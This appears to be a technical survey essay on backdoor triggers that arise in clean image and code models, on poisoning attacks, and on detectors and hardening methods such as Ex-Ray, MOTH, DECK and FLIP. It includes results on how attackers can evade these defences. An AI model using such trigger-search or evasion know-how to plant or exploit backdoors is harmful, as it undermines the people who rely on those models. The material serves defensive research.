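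| Invisible | Adds faint noise computed from the image | 95.53% | 73.45–99.60% |
| Blend | Mixes in a faint pattern | 86.39% | 61.34–99.91% |
| Reflection | Imitates a reflection in glass | 79.72% | 60.47–91.89% |
| SIG | Adds wave-shaped stripes | 68.65% | 39.32–86.31% |
| Filter | Changes the colour style | 67.99% | 29.51–94.41% |
| DFST | Adds a sunrise style | 89.78% | 74.12–98.08% |

These rates are somewhat inflated. For each model and type, the study reports the best result among the targets tried, so a random target would give a lower rate. The rates also cover the whole test set, including the tenth of images that already belong to the target class. If those all count as successes, the patch moves 87 percent of the other images and WaNet only 24 percent.

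Tao and colleagues conclude that clean models have no WaNet-type backdoors, so an attacker who wants one has to plant it. They explain that the small twists WaNet makes in lines do not occur in real photographs, so a model would not learn them from clean data.

The clearest case is a patch for VGG16, an ImageNet model from the PyTorch site. The patch covers 0.9 percent of the picture, about 22 by 22 pixels, and moved 93.82 percent of the 50,000 validation images to the target class. The injected patch that Tao and colleagues show for comparison covers 4.6 percent. A dynamic trigger made another PyTorch model classify every cat as a bird.

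All 14 text models had triggers of at most ten words that worked more than 80 percent of the time. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of film reviews from positive to negative 90 percent of the time. Another trigger, "compelling refreshing refreshing", changed it from negative to positive. The model's reaction to these words is understandable, but a person who read the whole review would not change their mind.

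In the ImageNet models, nearly all universal patches worked on more than 80 percent of images, while label-specific patches did less well. This is surprising because a universal patch also works as a label-specific one, so label-specific patches should be at least as easy to find for a given target. Tao and colleagues suggest that some models have learned more robust features for the pairs they tested. The random choice of targets may also have contributed.

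Tao and colleagues also looked for a kind of backdoor that no attacker had planted before. An image's frequencies describe how much of it consists of gradual changes in brightness and how much of rapid ones. With only small changes to these frequencies allowed, their search moved an average of 89.40 percent of inputs to class 1 (cars, in the usual numbering) in the 20 CIFAR-10 models. The trigger mostly alters high frequencies and looks like raindrops or ripples on the picture. Because this backdoor has no planted version to compare with, they had to choose the size limit themselves.

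### Does half a picture count?

The composite result is the highest in the table but the least convincing, because the size limit for this type of backdoor is half the image. The original attack teaches the model, for instance, that a car combined with an airplane is a cat, which is plainly wrong because a person sees no cat in such an image.

Because a clean model was never trained to respond to a trigger, the easiest way for a search to make it answer "airplane" is to put much of an airplane into the picture. The left half of the composite trigger that Tao and colleagues show resembles part of an airplane. "Airplane" is a defensible answer for a picture that is half dog and half airplane.

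If a person is evenly divided between "dog" and "airplane", the loss is 0.69, which is too high for the human-perception condition because it allows only a small average loss. The trigger passes only because the pragmatic version uses the number of changed pixels instead. The 99.95 percent result mostly shows that these models recognise an object from half a picture. The patch results do not have this problem, since a patch covering 1 percent of a stop sign would not make anyone mistake it for something else.

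### Searches since 2024

*Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports inherent backdoors in three other clean models, with triggers that worked on 81.42 percent of inputs in a model for handwritten digits, 73.66 percent in one for German traffic signs and 90.48 percent in one for faces.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, searched for backdoor triggers in language models that process computer code, across 44 combinations of model, task and target. Their triggers are new names for variables or functions. Renaming one variable "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice" made a defect-detection model classify a piece of defective code as sound. In defect detection, success rates ranged from 2.84 to 73.82 percent, compared with nearly 100 percent for injected backdoors. In summarising and repairing code, most triggers worked less than 10 percent of the time. The averages for summarising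 were 5.40 and 7.10 percent in the two larger models, which are small by current standards, with about a billion parameters each.

Chen, Sun and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors are prevalent in models nobody tampered with. Tao and colleagues' definition requires one transformation T to move most inputs to the target class, so a trigger that works on 5 percent of them is not a backdoor. Only some of the defect-detection results come close to meeting this requirement.

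Other researchers use the term "backdoor" so narrowly that clean models almost always count as backdoor-free. Abad and colleagues stamped their attack's trigger on images and found that clean models predicted the target label about as often as chance, around 10 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. They took this to confirm that the models have no "inherent backdoor region". The test shows only that one T fails, but under the definition a model has a backdoor if any T works.

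### Where the triggers come from

Tao and colleagues suspect that clean models pick up simple features of their training data, such as a certain combination of colours, and that the triggers supply those features. If so, different models trained on the same data should share triggers. To test this, they made four triggers using three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most worked more than 70 percent of the time. The weakest, a universal change of style, moved about half the test images to the target class in three of the models.

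The label-specific triggers in this test had class 5 as the victim and class 3 as the target, which are dog and cat in the usual numbering. The class distance between these two is among the smallest in CIFAR-10, so triggers for other pairs might transfer less well.

A second test used three models, each trained on a random 80 percent of the training data. The patches found for all three were mostly blue, and each worked on 80.9 to 96.3 percent of images when used on the other two models. Any two of these training subsets share 80 percent of their images on average, so the test shows only that the triggers still work when about a fifth of the training data is replaced.

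Architecture also matters, though less. Triggers usually transferred better between models of the same family, except for one label-specific patch that worked well everywhere. Triggers found on a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, rarely worked on a vision transformer. A dog-to-cat trigger found on the transformer succeeded 80.40 percent of the time there and 72.40 percent of the time on the ResNet-50. The transformer's trigger showed features of the target class, while the ResNet's looked like random pixels. This suggests at least two kinds of inherent trigger, those that contain real evidence for the target class and those that exploit a quirk of one kind of network.

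Tao and colleagues also retrained one model, changing one training setting at a time. With smaller batches (the groups of images used in each training step), the old triggers' success fell by around 20 percent, but the triggers still worked on about half the images or more. The number of passes through the data, the learning rate and the weight decay had little effect. Because the test used triggers made for other models, a lower success rate does not show that the retrained model has fewer backdoors. A new search might have found different ones.

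They conclude that the dataset is the main cause. The evidence supports a common cause in the data, but none of these experiments tested whether removing a suspected feature from the data stops the trigger from working. For code models, Chen, Sun and colleagues compared how often particular code features occur with each label. They also found that bias in the data can cause natural backdoors, while the training procedure hardly matters. This explanation fits some of their triggers better than others. In code search, where the model ranks code by how well it matches a query, renaming a variable to "filename", a word that appears in 3.66 percent of the dataset, raised an insecure piece of code from sixth place to second. Another trigger, for defect detection, is a long variable name containing "Token" and "Choice". "Token" appears in only 0.01 percent of the defect-detection data and "Choice"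 in none of it, so the model can hardly have learned this trigger from a biased dataset.

### Adversarially trained models

Adversarial training trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. If inherent backdoors were just a form of sensitivity to small changes, adversarial training should remove them. Tao and colleagues tested five ImageNet models that other researchers had adversarially trained with different L2 limits ε on the size of the perturbations.

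At the lower training strengths, patches within the size limit still worked more than 70 percent of the time. At ε = 5, the smallest patch found exceeded the limit, but the model's accuracy on clean images was only 56.13 percent, compared with 75.80 percent for a normal model. The success rate of style changes fell to 20 percent at ε = 1 but was 60 percent at ε = 3. So adversarial training helps somewhat but lowers accuracy considerably, and stronger training does not always help more. One reason may be that the training protects each image against a small L2 change, while a patch may change a few pixels by any amount.

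### Defences that miss them

Most defences look for features foreign to the normal data, which inherent triggers often lack. STRIP, for example, blends each incoming image with many clean images. A planted trigger tends to force the same label across the blends, which is how STRIP detects it. Tao and colleagues set STRIP to reject 1 percent of clean images and tested it on 20 ImageNet models. It let through fewer than 20 percent of the images with a universal inherent patch in only four models. It met the same threshold for label-specific patches in one model and for style changes in none.

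They explain that an inherent trigger consists of features the model normally uses, so it gets mixed up with similar features in clean images. Activation Clustering, which looks for a separate group of triggered images in the network's activations, failed for the same reason. Chen, Sun and colleagues found a similar result in a code model, where inputs with injected triggers formed clear clusters in the deeper layers but inputs with natural triggers remained mixed with clean ones.

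PatchCleanser masks different parts of an image and guarantees a label if the model's predictions agree. It guaranteed the right label for only 0.20 percent of images with an inherent patch and for none with the other backdoor types tested. Masks large enough to hide a spread-out trigger also hide the object. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, left nearly all the inherent backdoors working.

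*Neural Cleanse* found 24 inherent backdoors in the downloaded models, ABS found 53 and a scanner called Pixel found 65, compared with 315 for the new search. These three existing scanners look for patches, and all the backdoors they found were patches, so much of the gap comes from the wider range of transformations in the new search.

### Clean models that look poisoned

For someone checking whether a supplier tampered with a model, each of those 65 finds would be a false alarm. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *EX-RAY* that up to 40 percent of the 552 clean models in the second round of the TrojAI competition had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from injected ones.

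Many of these models classified artificial traffic signs, and some of the signs were nearly alike. In one clean model, two classes were blue octagons with different small symbols in the middle. ABS found a trigger that resembled the target class's symbol. It was about as small as a planted trigger, so both ABS and *Neural Cleanse* reported the model as poisoned. The same thing happens with real photographs. In a clean ImageNet model, a 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird, made the model classify 78 percent of hummingbird images as juncos.

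A stricter size limit does not solve the problem, because the injected triggers in that round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues allowed triggers up to 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. In the next round, the organisers used adversarial training to move the classes farther apart and suppress natural triggers.

A detector that examines weights can also raise a false alarm when the model has no inherent backdoor, meaning that no T exists. One such detector for language models, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), initially flagged two of six clean models only because they had been trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. After a correction for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of them.

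### How Ex-Ray separates triggers from class features

Ex-Ray compares a trigger's effect inside the model with the ordinary differences between the victim and target classes, and treats the trigger as natural if the two are largely the same.

As in FeatureRE, A is the part of the model that computes features, and B is the part that computes the label from them. Take an image x of victim class a and an image z of target class b. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest list of weights u, one for each feature and each between 0 and 1, such that

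B((1 − u)·A(x) + u·A(z)) = b

B(u·A(x) + (1 − u)·A(z)) = a

The two images exchange the features where u is 1 and keep their own where u is 0. Liu and colleagues require both conditions because a search in one direction can miss a trigger that works by suppressing features of the victim class instead of adding features of the target.

Ex-Ray computes one list, u1, from clean images of the two classes and another, u2, from victim images with and without the trigger. It calls the trigger natural if

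Σ min(u1, u2) > β · min(Σu1, Σu2)

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose there are five features and u1 = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). If u2 = (0, 0, 0.8, 0, 1), the overlap is 1.8 and the smaller total is also 1.8, so the lists agree completely and the trigger looks natural. If u2 = (1, 0.7, 0, 0, 0.1), the overlap is 0.1 out of 1.8, or 6 percent, and the trigger looks injected. As a further check, Ex-Ray tests whether each list can do the other's job, and also accepts the trigger as natural if both succeed.

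Liu and colleagues applied this to the triggers that ABS found in three rounds of TrojAI. These are the results for polygon-shaped patches:

| Round | Backdoored models flagged, ABS alone | With Ex-Ray | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | With Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| 3 | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| 4 | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |

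Ex-Ray removes most of the false alarms but also dismisses some real attacks. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common tampering is. If 1 percent of models were backdoored and the round 2 rates applied, about 1 in 43 models flagged by ABS would be backdoored. Ex-Ray would raise that to about 1 in 6, but would miss 28 percent of the backdoored models instead of 8 percent.

Ex-Ray wrongly flagged one clean model whose two classes were so similar that an arbitrary pattern was enough to make the model confuse them. The pattern did not resemble the difference between the classes, so Ex-Ray classified it as an injected trigger. Ex-Ray also missed a backdoored model in which the main difference between the classes was a red border instead of a white one. The attacker's trigger happened to be a red polygon, so Ex-Ray classified it as natural.

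An attacker can also try to cause the second kind of mistake. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoored network so that triggered images produced activations similar to those of real target images. Against the strongest workable version of this attack, Ex-Ray could still catch the backdoored network only if it also flagged 65 percent of clean ones. The attack reduced the network's accuracy from 89 to 82 percent, which might make a user suspicious.

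### Can anyone tell a trigger from a feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that such mistakes are unavoidable in general. They consider a defender who has the training data and wants to find the poisoned examples. To illustrate, they pasted hats on some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on this data tended to classify pictures of other things as "cat" when they added a hat.

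An attacker could add hats to pictures of cats as a backdoor trigger, but somebody could also have collected the same pictures honestly from owners who dress up their cats. The dataset would be identical, so no method that examines only the dataset could distinguish the two cases. Likewise, if both cases produce the same network M, no test of M alone can distinguish them.

An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a normally trained model predict "tennis ball", and that deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models.

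Classical statistics can detect planted data points because it assumes something about the clean ones, for example that they follow a normal distribution. No comparable description exists for photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore argue that every defence must rely on some assumption, and they show how an attacker can violate the common ones:

- Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's activations, but an attacker can train for overlap.
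- Some assume a small or simple trigger, but a hat is neither.
- Some assume that poisoned examples do not help the model on clean data, but poisoned examples with correct labels can help.
- Some assume that features found in many examples are enough for good accuracy, but real datasets also contain important rare features.

This list should also include Ex-Ray's assumption that an injected trigger differs from the ordinary features of the target class. The assumption failed for the red polygon, though nobody had designed the polygon to break it.

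#### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues then propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature φ is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a hat". Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with this feature, measured against their training labels, when k other examples with the feature are in the training set. The strength of the feature at k is

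s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. A few pictures of a rare dog breed help a model a great deal with that breed, while one more picture with grass in it makes almost no difference. If p examples contain the trigger, the assumption is that at a chosen fraction α of p, the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature with p examples by at least some margin δ.

The argument for treating the trigger as the strongest feature starts from the attacker's aims. The trigger should hardly work without poisoned examples and should work well with all p, so somewhere in between, adding examples must help a lot. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first.

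To measure strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 CIFAR-10 models for each of eight attacks, each on a random half of the data. The assumption held in seven cases. In the eighth, 5 percent of the data was poisoned, so a random half still contained about 1,250 poisoned examples. The models had already learned the trigger completely, so one more example changed nothing and the measured strength was zero. The strength reappeared when they used random subsets of 30 percent instead, which shows that a strong attack can look weak if it is measured at the wrong subset size.

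The defence removes the examples with the highest scores, usually a tenth of the data, and trains a new model on the rest. Accuracy on triggered images, which had been as low as 11 percent, rose to between 83 and 85 percent in all eight cases, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. On a clean dataset, the same procedure would presumably remove examples of some strong but legitimate feature.

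The assumption requires that the trigger hardly work without poisoned examples, so it does not cover inherent backdoors such as the tennis ball, which works without them. Strength also depends on the training data, so a user who has only M cannot measure it.

### Vulnerability or backdoor?

Researchers disagree about whether a small, effective T in a clean model should be called a backdoor. Tao and colleagues judge it by what an attacker can do with it. They assume the attacker has the model and a few images, which is enough to search for a trigger, and they consider inherent backdoors as dangerous as injected ones. A misread stop sign does the same harm whether or not anyone tampered with the training. Chen, Sun and colleagues also use the term "natural backdoor" to stress the resemblance to unintended software flaws.

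Liu and colleagues instead stress how natural backdoors differ from injected ones. A model that distinguishes juncos from hummingbirds has to respond to a junco's beak, and they argue that nobody should blame its makers for that. They want backdoor scanners held to the same standard as virus scanners, which would be useless if they constantly raised false alarms. The right response also differs, since users can treat a naturally vulnerable model with caution but should not use a sabotaged one. In their tests, natural backdoors were also harder to remove than injected ones.

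The two positions address different questions, one about whether anybody can exploit the model and the other about whether anybody tampered with it. They don't come from rival groups, since all six people who wrote *EX-RAY* are among the ten who wrote the 2024 study.

Reese and colleagues define AI trojans as malicious and intentional. They put "natural" in quotation marks when they apply the word to clean models, and in their detailed analysis they mostly write "natural vulnerabilities". Their example is a model that always associates cows with grass. They acknowledge that such shortcuts make the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear, and that methods for finding trojans can help find ordinary safety flaws.

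This wording seems better to me than calling everything a backdoor, and it fits the software analogy, since a backdoor in ordinary software is usually a way in that somebody made on purpose. The formal term in the 2024 definition is "backdoor vulnerability".

A backdoor's origin also matters in practice. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose the trigger, including a kind that clean models lack, such as WaNet's warping. They also know the trigger without seeing the finished model. An attacker who relies on an inherent backdoor can only use triggers found by searching a model. But since triggers often transfer between models trained on the same data, that attacker may be able to find a trigger in their own model and use it on one they cannot access.

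"Natural backdoor" also has other meanings. *Isolate Trigger* uses it for the underlying conditions that make a model misjudge its inputs, which is broad enough to include inadequate training. *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, by Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), uses it for everyday objects that already appear in many pictures of a dataset and could serve as triggers. They drew a network linking objects that occur together in ImageNet and in Open Images, another photo collection, and looked for well-connected ones. Jeans, for example, often appear alongside skateboards, guitars and motorcycles. If an attacker relabels the pictures that contain jeans and trains a model on them, jeans become a trigger. This is an injected backdoor because the attacker adds false labels, even though the pictures are natural.

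## Hardening a model by enlarging class distances

A trigger that covers half a picture is easier to notice than one that covers a few pixels, so an attacker has little use for a model whose backdoors are all large. Tao and colleagues propose retraining finished models to enlarge their class distances. They call the goal model orthogonalization and define it as finding weights θ that achieve both

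- argmax over θ of P(M(x; θ) = y), and
- argmax over θ of Σ‖a → b‖, summed over all ordered pairs of classes.

Here y is the correct label of x, so the first line maximizes accuracy and the second maximizes total class distance. Usually no single θ does both. Maximizing distance alone would lead to useless models, because a model that never outputs b has no backdoor to b. In practice, Tao and colleagues enlarge the distances until accuracy has fallen by a preset amount.

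The sum of the class distances can rise a lot while the smallest distance stays the same, and an attacker who can choose the classes needs only one pair with a small distance. Maximizing the smallest distance would address this, but training might then be limited to pairs like cats and dogs, whose distance can hardly grow.

### Turning the boundary

"Orthogonal" refers to a right angle between the decision boundary and the line that joins the centres of two classes. Suppose the boundary is flat, w is the vector of length 1 perpendicular to it, and the centres μa and μb lie on opposite sides. The distances from the two centres to the boundary add up to

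|w · (μa − μb)|

The sum of the two distances is largest when w points along the line between the centres, which makes the boundary perpendicular to that line. The sum depends only on the boundary's orientation, because moving the boundary towards one class shortens one distance and lengthens the other by the same amount.

In the earlier example with a second number t, the poisoned model answered b when x + 10t was above 0. The class centres were at x = −3 and x = 1, both with t = 0. If t can increase or decrease, the centres are 0.30 and 0.10 from this boundary. Rotating the boundary to x = 0 increases these distances to 3 and 1 without changing any answers on clean inputs. Real boundaries are curved, and class distance also depends on how spread out a class is, so placing the boundary at a right angle to the line between the centres is only a guide.

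Tao and colleagues turn the boundary by searching for the smallest trigger that moves class a to class b, stamping it on images of a, and training the model to label these images a. In the example, the trigger might move the centre of class a to (−3, 0.31), which the model labels b. Training the model to label that point a reduces the weight on t, so the next search needs a larger trigger.

The model can also fit the stamped images of class a by sliding the boundary towards class b, which shortens the distance from b to a. Training on stamped images of b then pushes the boundary back. Tao and colleagues saw this in a CIFAR-10 network when they hardened one direction at a time. Between iterations 250 and 400, the distance from plane to deer fell while the distance from deer to plane kept growing. When they put both kinds of stamped image in the same batch, both distances grew steadily. Sliding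 the boundary cannot fit both kinds at once, so the network has to turn or bend it.

### The MOTH algorithm

Tao and colleagues' algorithm, MOTH (from Model OrTHogonalization), starts from a trained model and works as follows:

1. Warm-up: for each class, find one trigger that moves images of all other classes to it, and record how much the loss falls for each of those classes.
2. Choose a pair of classes whose distances seem likely to grow.
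3. Search for the smallest trigger in each direction, optimizing both together.
4. Stamp the triggers on images of the two classes, keep the true labels, and update the model's weights.
5. Repeat from step 2 until accuracy falls to the limit.

The warm-up needs only n searches for n classes, instead of n(n − 1). A large fall in the loss means that a class started far from the target, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign that the distance can still grow. As training goes on, they rely less on the warm-up and more on each pair's measured progress:

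v = Σ (1/2)^(q−i) · (d_i − d_(i−1)) / d_(i−1)

Here q is the number of times MOTH has chosen the pair, i runs from 1 to q, and d_i is the trigger size found the i-th time. Suppose the sizes for one pair are 40, 50 and 60. The increases are 25 and 20 percent, and the older one gets half the weight, so v = 0.325. For a pair with sizes 40, 41 and 41, v is only 0.0125. MOTH usually picks the most promising pair, but 30 percent of the time it picks one at random, in case the early estimates were wrong.

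Each search starts from the pair's previous triggers, which often still work on 40 to 60 percent of images despite the training in between. The search can therefore be used mainly to make the triggers smaller.

### How much the distances grow

These are results for one CIFAR-10 architecture, ResNet20, with distances averaged over all 90 ordered pairs:

| Training | Accuracy | Average class distance |
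|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.52% | 53.49 |
| On universal perturbations | 90.04% | 96.00 |
| Normal, then all pairs equally | 88.78% | 111.09 |
| Normal, then MOTH | 90.34% | 109.70 |
| Adversarial | 74.87% | 209.59 |
| Adversarial, then MOTH | 74.04% | 270.57 |

MOTH roughly doubled the distance between classes and lowered accuracy by 1.18 percentage points. It took 30 minutes, compared with 120 for hardening all pairs equally. When Tao and colleagues hardened one direction at a time, the average distance increase per pair was 79 percent, compared with 109 percent for MOTH. That version lowered accuracy by only 0.83 points, so the difference in distance might be smaller at equal accuracy.

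When there are many classes, hardening only selected pairs can increase class distances less than hardening all pairs. On a network for 43 German traffic signs, MOTH took 74 minutes and reached an average distance of 117, while hardening all pairs took 1,684 minutes and reached 167. Neither method reduced accuracy.

MOTH increased class distances by an average of 119.87 percent on nine normally trained networks, 52.87 percent on nine adversarially trained ones, and 232.39 percent on 30 models from the TrojAI competition. The average over all 48 models matches Tao and colleagues' headline figure of 177.63 percent.

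Adversarial training produced much larger distances than MOTH on CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy by about 17 points. On a network for house numbers (SVHN), it did worse than MOTH on both measures, with a distance of 90 compared with 131 and an accuracy of 91.6 percent compared with 95.0 percent.

Training on universal perturbations gave uneven results. In another CIFAR-10 network, it slightly reduced the average class distance, from 60.67 to 57.56. Tao and colleagues explain that a universal perturbation may move images of one class to several others, so training on it does not specifically remove the shortcut between a particular pair of classes.

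### False alarms and planted triggers

Larger distances should make it easier to tell a planted trigger from the small triggers that clean models naturally have. In the fourth round of TrojAI, the best scanner wrongly flagged 32 clean models. Tao and colleagues hardened these 32 models, which lowered their accuracy by an average of 0.13 percent, and ran the scanner again. It flagged six of them and still found all the poisoned models it had found before.

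They hardened only models they knew were clean. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether it is clean, and hardening a poisoned model would remove the evidence of the backdoor. The result is more relevant to their proposal that publishers harden models before release and publish the class distances. If someone later plants a small trigger, the distance between the victim and target classes will be far below the published value.

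MOTH can also repair a poisoned model. Tao and colleagues tested it on 59 TrojAI models with polygon-shaped triggers, each of which worked on one victim class, using 5 percent of the original training data. MOTH reduced the triggers' success rate from almost 100 percent to an average of 1 percent, with an accuracy loss below 0.2 percent. Fine-tuning on clean images and the repair step of *Neural Cleanse* each removed the backdoor from only seven models. *Neural Cleanse* searches for the smallest trigger once and trains the model against it, but that trigger may be inherent, in which case the planted one survives. MOTH keeps searching as the model changes and covers many class pairs.

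### Where hardening stops

The distance between some classes soon reaches a limit. In one CIFAR-10 network, the distance from bird to horse rose from 37 to 61 within 38 iterations and then stopped growing, while the distance between deer and horse barely grew.

Similar classes also explain why some of the six remaining models still caused false alarms. In one model, two road signs differed only by an arrow in the middle. MOTH raised the distance between them from 1,842 to 3,964, which corresponds to a patch of about 36 by 36 pixels. That is still below the 4,215 that Tao and colleagues give for a planted trigger. A model that distinguishes the signs has to respond to the arrow, so a trigger that imitates the arrow will always work.

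Hardening does not protect against attacks on single images either. Tao and colleagues tested the ResNet20 network with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard search for adversarial examples, and found no change. *DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that accuracy under this attack was 0 percent both before and after hardening. Hardening had doubled the size of the smallest shared patch, but a tiny change specific to each image could still cause an error.

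Triggers that change much of the picture are also a problem. In four networks with planted composite backdoors, MOTH reduced the success rate from 88–100 percent to 18–45 percent. The composite triggers that the 2024 study found in clean models could cover half the picture, or 512 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. An average patch distance of 110 is well below that limit, so an attacker still has plenty of room. In that study, Tao and colleagues conclude only that hardening might remove inherent backdoors "to some extent".

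### Hardening against changes to the whole image

*DECK* extends the method to what Tao and colleagues call pervasive backdoors, such as colour filters and warping, which change nearly every pixel. The researchers measure the size of a change by passing the original and altered images through a ready-made network and taking the mean squared difference between the resulting features, rather than by counting changed pixels.

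DECK generates triggers with the kind of transformation described earlier, which places a convolution between an encoder and a decoder. A single convolution applies the same rule everywhere, but some image filters change different parts of an image differently. The "Toaster" filter, for example, makes the middle dark orange and the surroundings lighter. DECK therefore divides the grid of features into regions and optimizes a separate convolution for each. Further penalties keep the result close to the original in structure and prevent abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. DECK applies these changes to training images but keeps their true labels. It chooses pairs of classes much as MOTH does.

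Increasing one distance can reduce the other. In one SVHN network, MOTH increased the average patch distance from 55 to 161 but reduced the distance measured by DECK from 36.4 to 27.5. Hardening the original network with DECK raised the latter distance to 87.2. Across five normally trained networks, DECK increased its distance measure by 63.9 percent on average, while MOTH reduced it by 0.3 percent.

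Measuring class distances with a method's own triggers favours that method, so Tao and colleagues also measured two of the networks with a simpler colour filter. By that measure, DECK increased the distances by 20 and 148 percent. MOTH increased them by 10 percent in one network and reduced them by 69 percent in the other. A claim that a model has large class distances therefore needs to specify the family of transformations used to measure them.

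They also tried to remove pervasive backdoors from 50 poisoned models. In 34 of these, the trigger was a colour filter, and DECK reduced its average success rate to 0.55 percent. The triggers in the other 16 were of five harder kinds, including warping, stripes and a sunrise style. DECK reduced their average success rate from 97.2 to 4.9 percent, while MOTH reduced it to 31.7 percent.

An attacker who knows about DECK can apply it while poisoning the model. When Tao and colleagues tried this with 20 percent of the data poisoned, the trigger worked 60 percent of the time and the network's accuracy was 84 percent, well below the usual 92. Poisoning half the data raised the success rate to 75 percent but lowered accuracy to 68 percent, a drop that would be hard to hide. Another round of DECK reduced both success rates below 10 percent.

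### Hardening when the data is spread among many clients

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. A server sends out the current weights, each selected client trains on its own examples and returns new weights, and the server combines them. A malicious client can plant a backdoor in the shared model by training on triggered images. The server never receives the images, and honest clients do not know the trigger.

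In *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022), the honest clients harden the model during their own training. Each client searches the weights it receives for small triggers, stamps them on its images, and trains on them with their true labels. The server then averages the hardened weights with the malicious ones. A client may have almost no images of some classes, so it can't always harden both directions of a pair. If it has more than five images of each class, it generates both triggers together. Otherwise, it hardens only the direction for which it has images. At inference, FLIP also rejects inputs the model classifies with low confidence, because hardening tends to lower the model's confidence on triggered images.

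In the main experiments, each round included four attackers and six honest clients. These are the results when attackers took part in every round, with Krum, an older defence that selects a client update close to the others, for comparison:

| Dataset | Accuracy / attack success, no defence | Krum | FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% / 100% | 97.6% / 0.1% | 96.6% / 1.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 80.4% / 100% | 73.2% / 20.0% | 73.0% / 17.7% |
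| CIFAR-10 | 77.8% / 84.7% | 40.3% / 18.8% | 71.3% / 22.9% |

Krum did better than FLIP on MNIST in both respects, although Zhang and colleagues write that all existing defences fail in this setting. FLIP's clearest advantage is on CIFAR-10, where Krum ruined the model's accuracy and eight other defences left the attack's success rate at 63 percent or more.

They also offer a proof for a model with a single layer, one honest client and one malicious one. If the defence changes the weights by ΔW, the change in the loss on an input x with label q satisfies

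min over t of (xΔW)_t − (xΔW)_q ≤ L′ − L ≤ max over t of (xΔW)_t − (xΔW)_q

The vector xΔW contains the changes in the class scores that the model turns into probabilities. Cross-entropy equals the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores, minus the score of class q. The first term changes by at least the smallest change in any score and at most the largest, which gives the two bounds.

From this, they derive how accurately the honest client must recover the attacker's trigger to keep the loss on triggered images, measured against the attacker's label, from falling. A client that doesn't know the trigger can't check whether its recovery is accurate enough. The result also doesn't imply any particular attack success rate, since the loss can rise slightly without changing any predicted label. In an experiment with this simple model under continuous attack, the attack success rate fell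 from 63.8 to 4.9 percent.

### Does removing one trigger remove the backdoor?

Researchers often test a repair by measuring how often the attacker's trigger still works. Abad and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because other triggers may exploit the same flaw. They split the model into a part φ that computes features and a part g that computes the label, and assume that the trigger moves images into a "backdoor region" of feature space. An alternative trigger is any transformation π′ that differs from the original but still moves images into this region, so that

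P(g(φ(π′(x))) = b) is large.

The definition's precision depends on how the backdoor region is specified. Abad and colleagues first describe the region as part of the set of features that the model labels b, but later as that whole set. Under the second description, every successful targeted adversarial attack is an alternative trigger, and even ordinary images of class b lie in the backdoor region.

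They make the idea more specific by computing a backdoor direction. They average the features of triggered images, subtract the average for the same images without the trigger, and scale the result to length 1. In a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor, they moved the features of 100 clean images along this direction. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7 percent to about 90 percent when the features had moved 60 percent as far as the trigger usually moves them, and to nearly 100 percent when they had moved the full distance.

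Abad and colleagues argue that alternative triggers exist because many changes to an image can produce the same shift. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the networks they used reduce it to 512 features. If that reduction were linear, at least 2,560 dimensions of image changes would have no effect on the features, and adding any such change to a trigger would give another trigger. But real networks are not linear, and the altered image must stay within the permitted pixel values and size limit. Abad and colleagues say they prove that alternative triggers are inevitable, but they give this kind of explanation rather than a theorem.

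Their attack starts from a clean image and looks for a nearby one that maximizes

−loss for class b + β · ⟨φ(x), d⟩

where d is the backdoor direction and β sets its weight. They repaired CIFAR-10 networks with two existing methods and then ran the attack. BAN fine-tunes a network while adding harmful noise to its neurons, and NAD trains it to imitate the internal attention patterns of a clean network.

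| Planted backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | New attack after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | New attack after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

They also fine-tuned backdoored networks on images with the new triggers and the correct labels. After this, the triggers still worked 97.7 percent of the time in the network with the patch backdoor.

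I don't think these numbers show that the planted backdoor survived, because the attack optimizes a separate change for each image, and such attacks also work on normally trained networks. Even before repair, an ordinary targeted attack that ignored the backdoor direction succeeded 97 to 99 percent of the time for three of the four backdoors, while changing no pixel by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The results lack a comparison with the same attack on clean networks. If it succeeded about as often there, the repaired networks would be no worse than clean ones. A network hardened with MOTH would almost certainly fail this test too, because its accuracy under PGD is zero.

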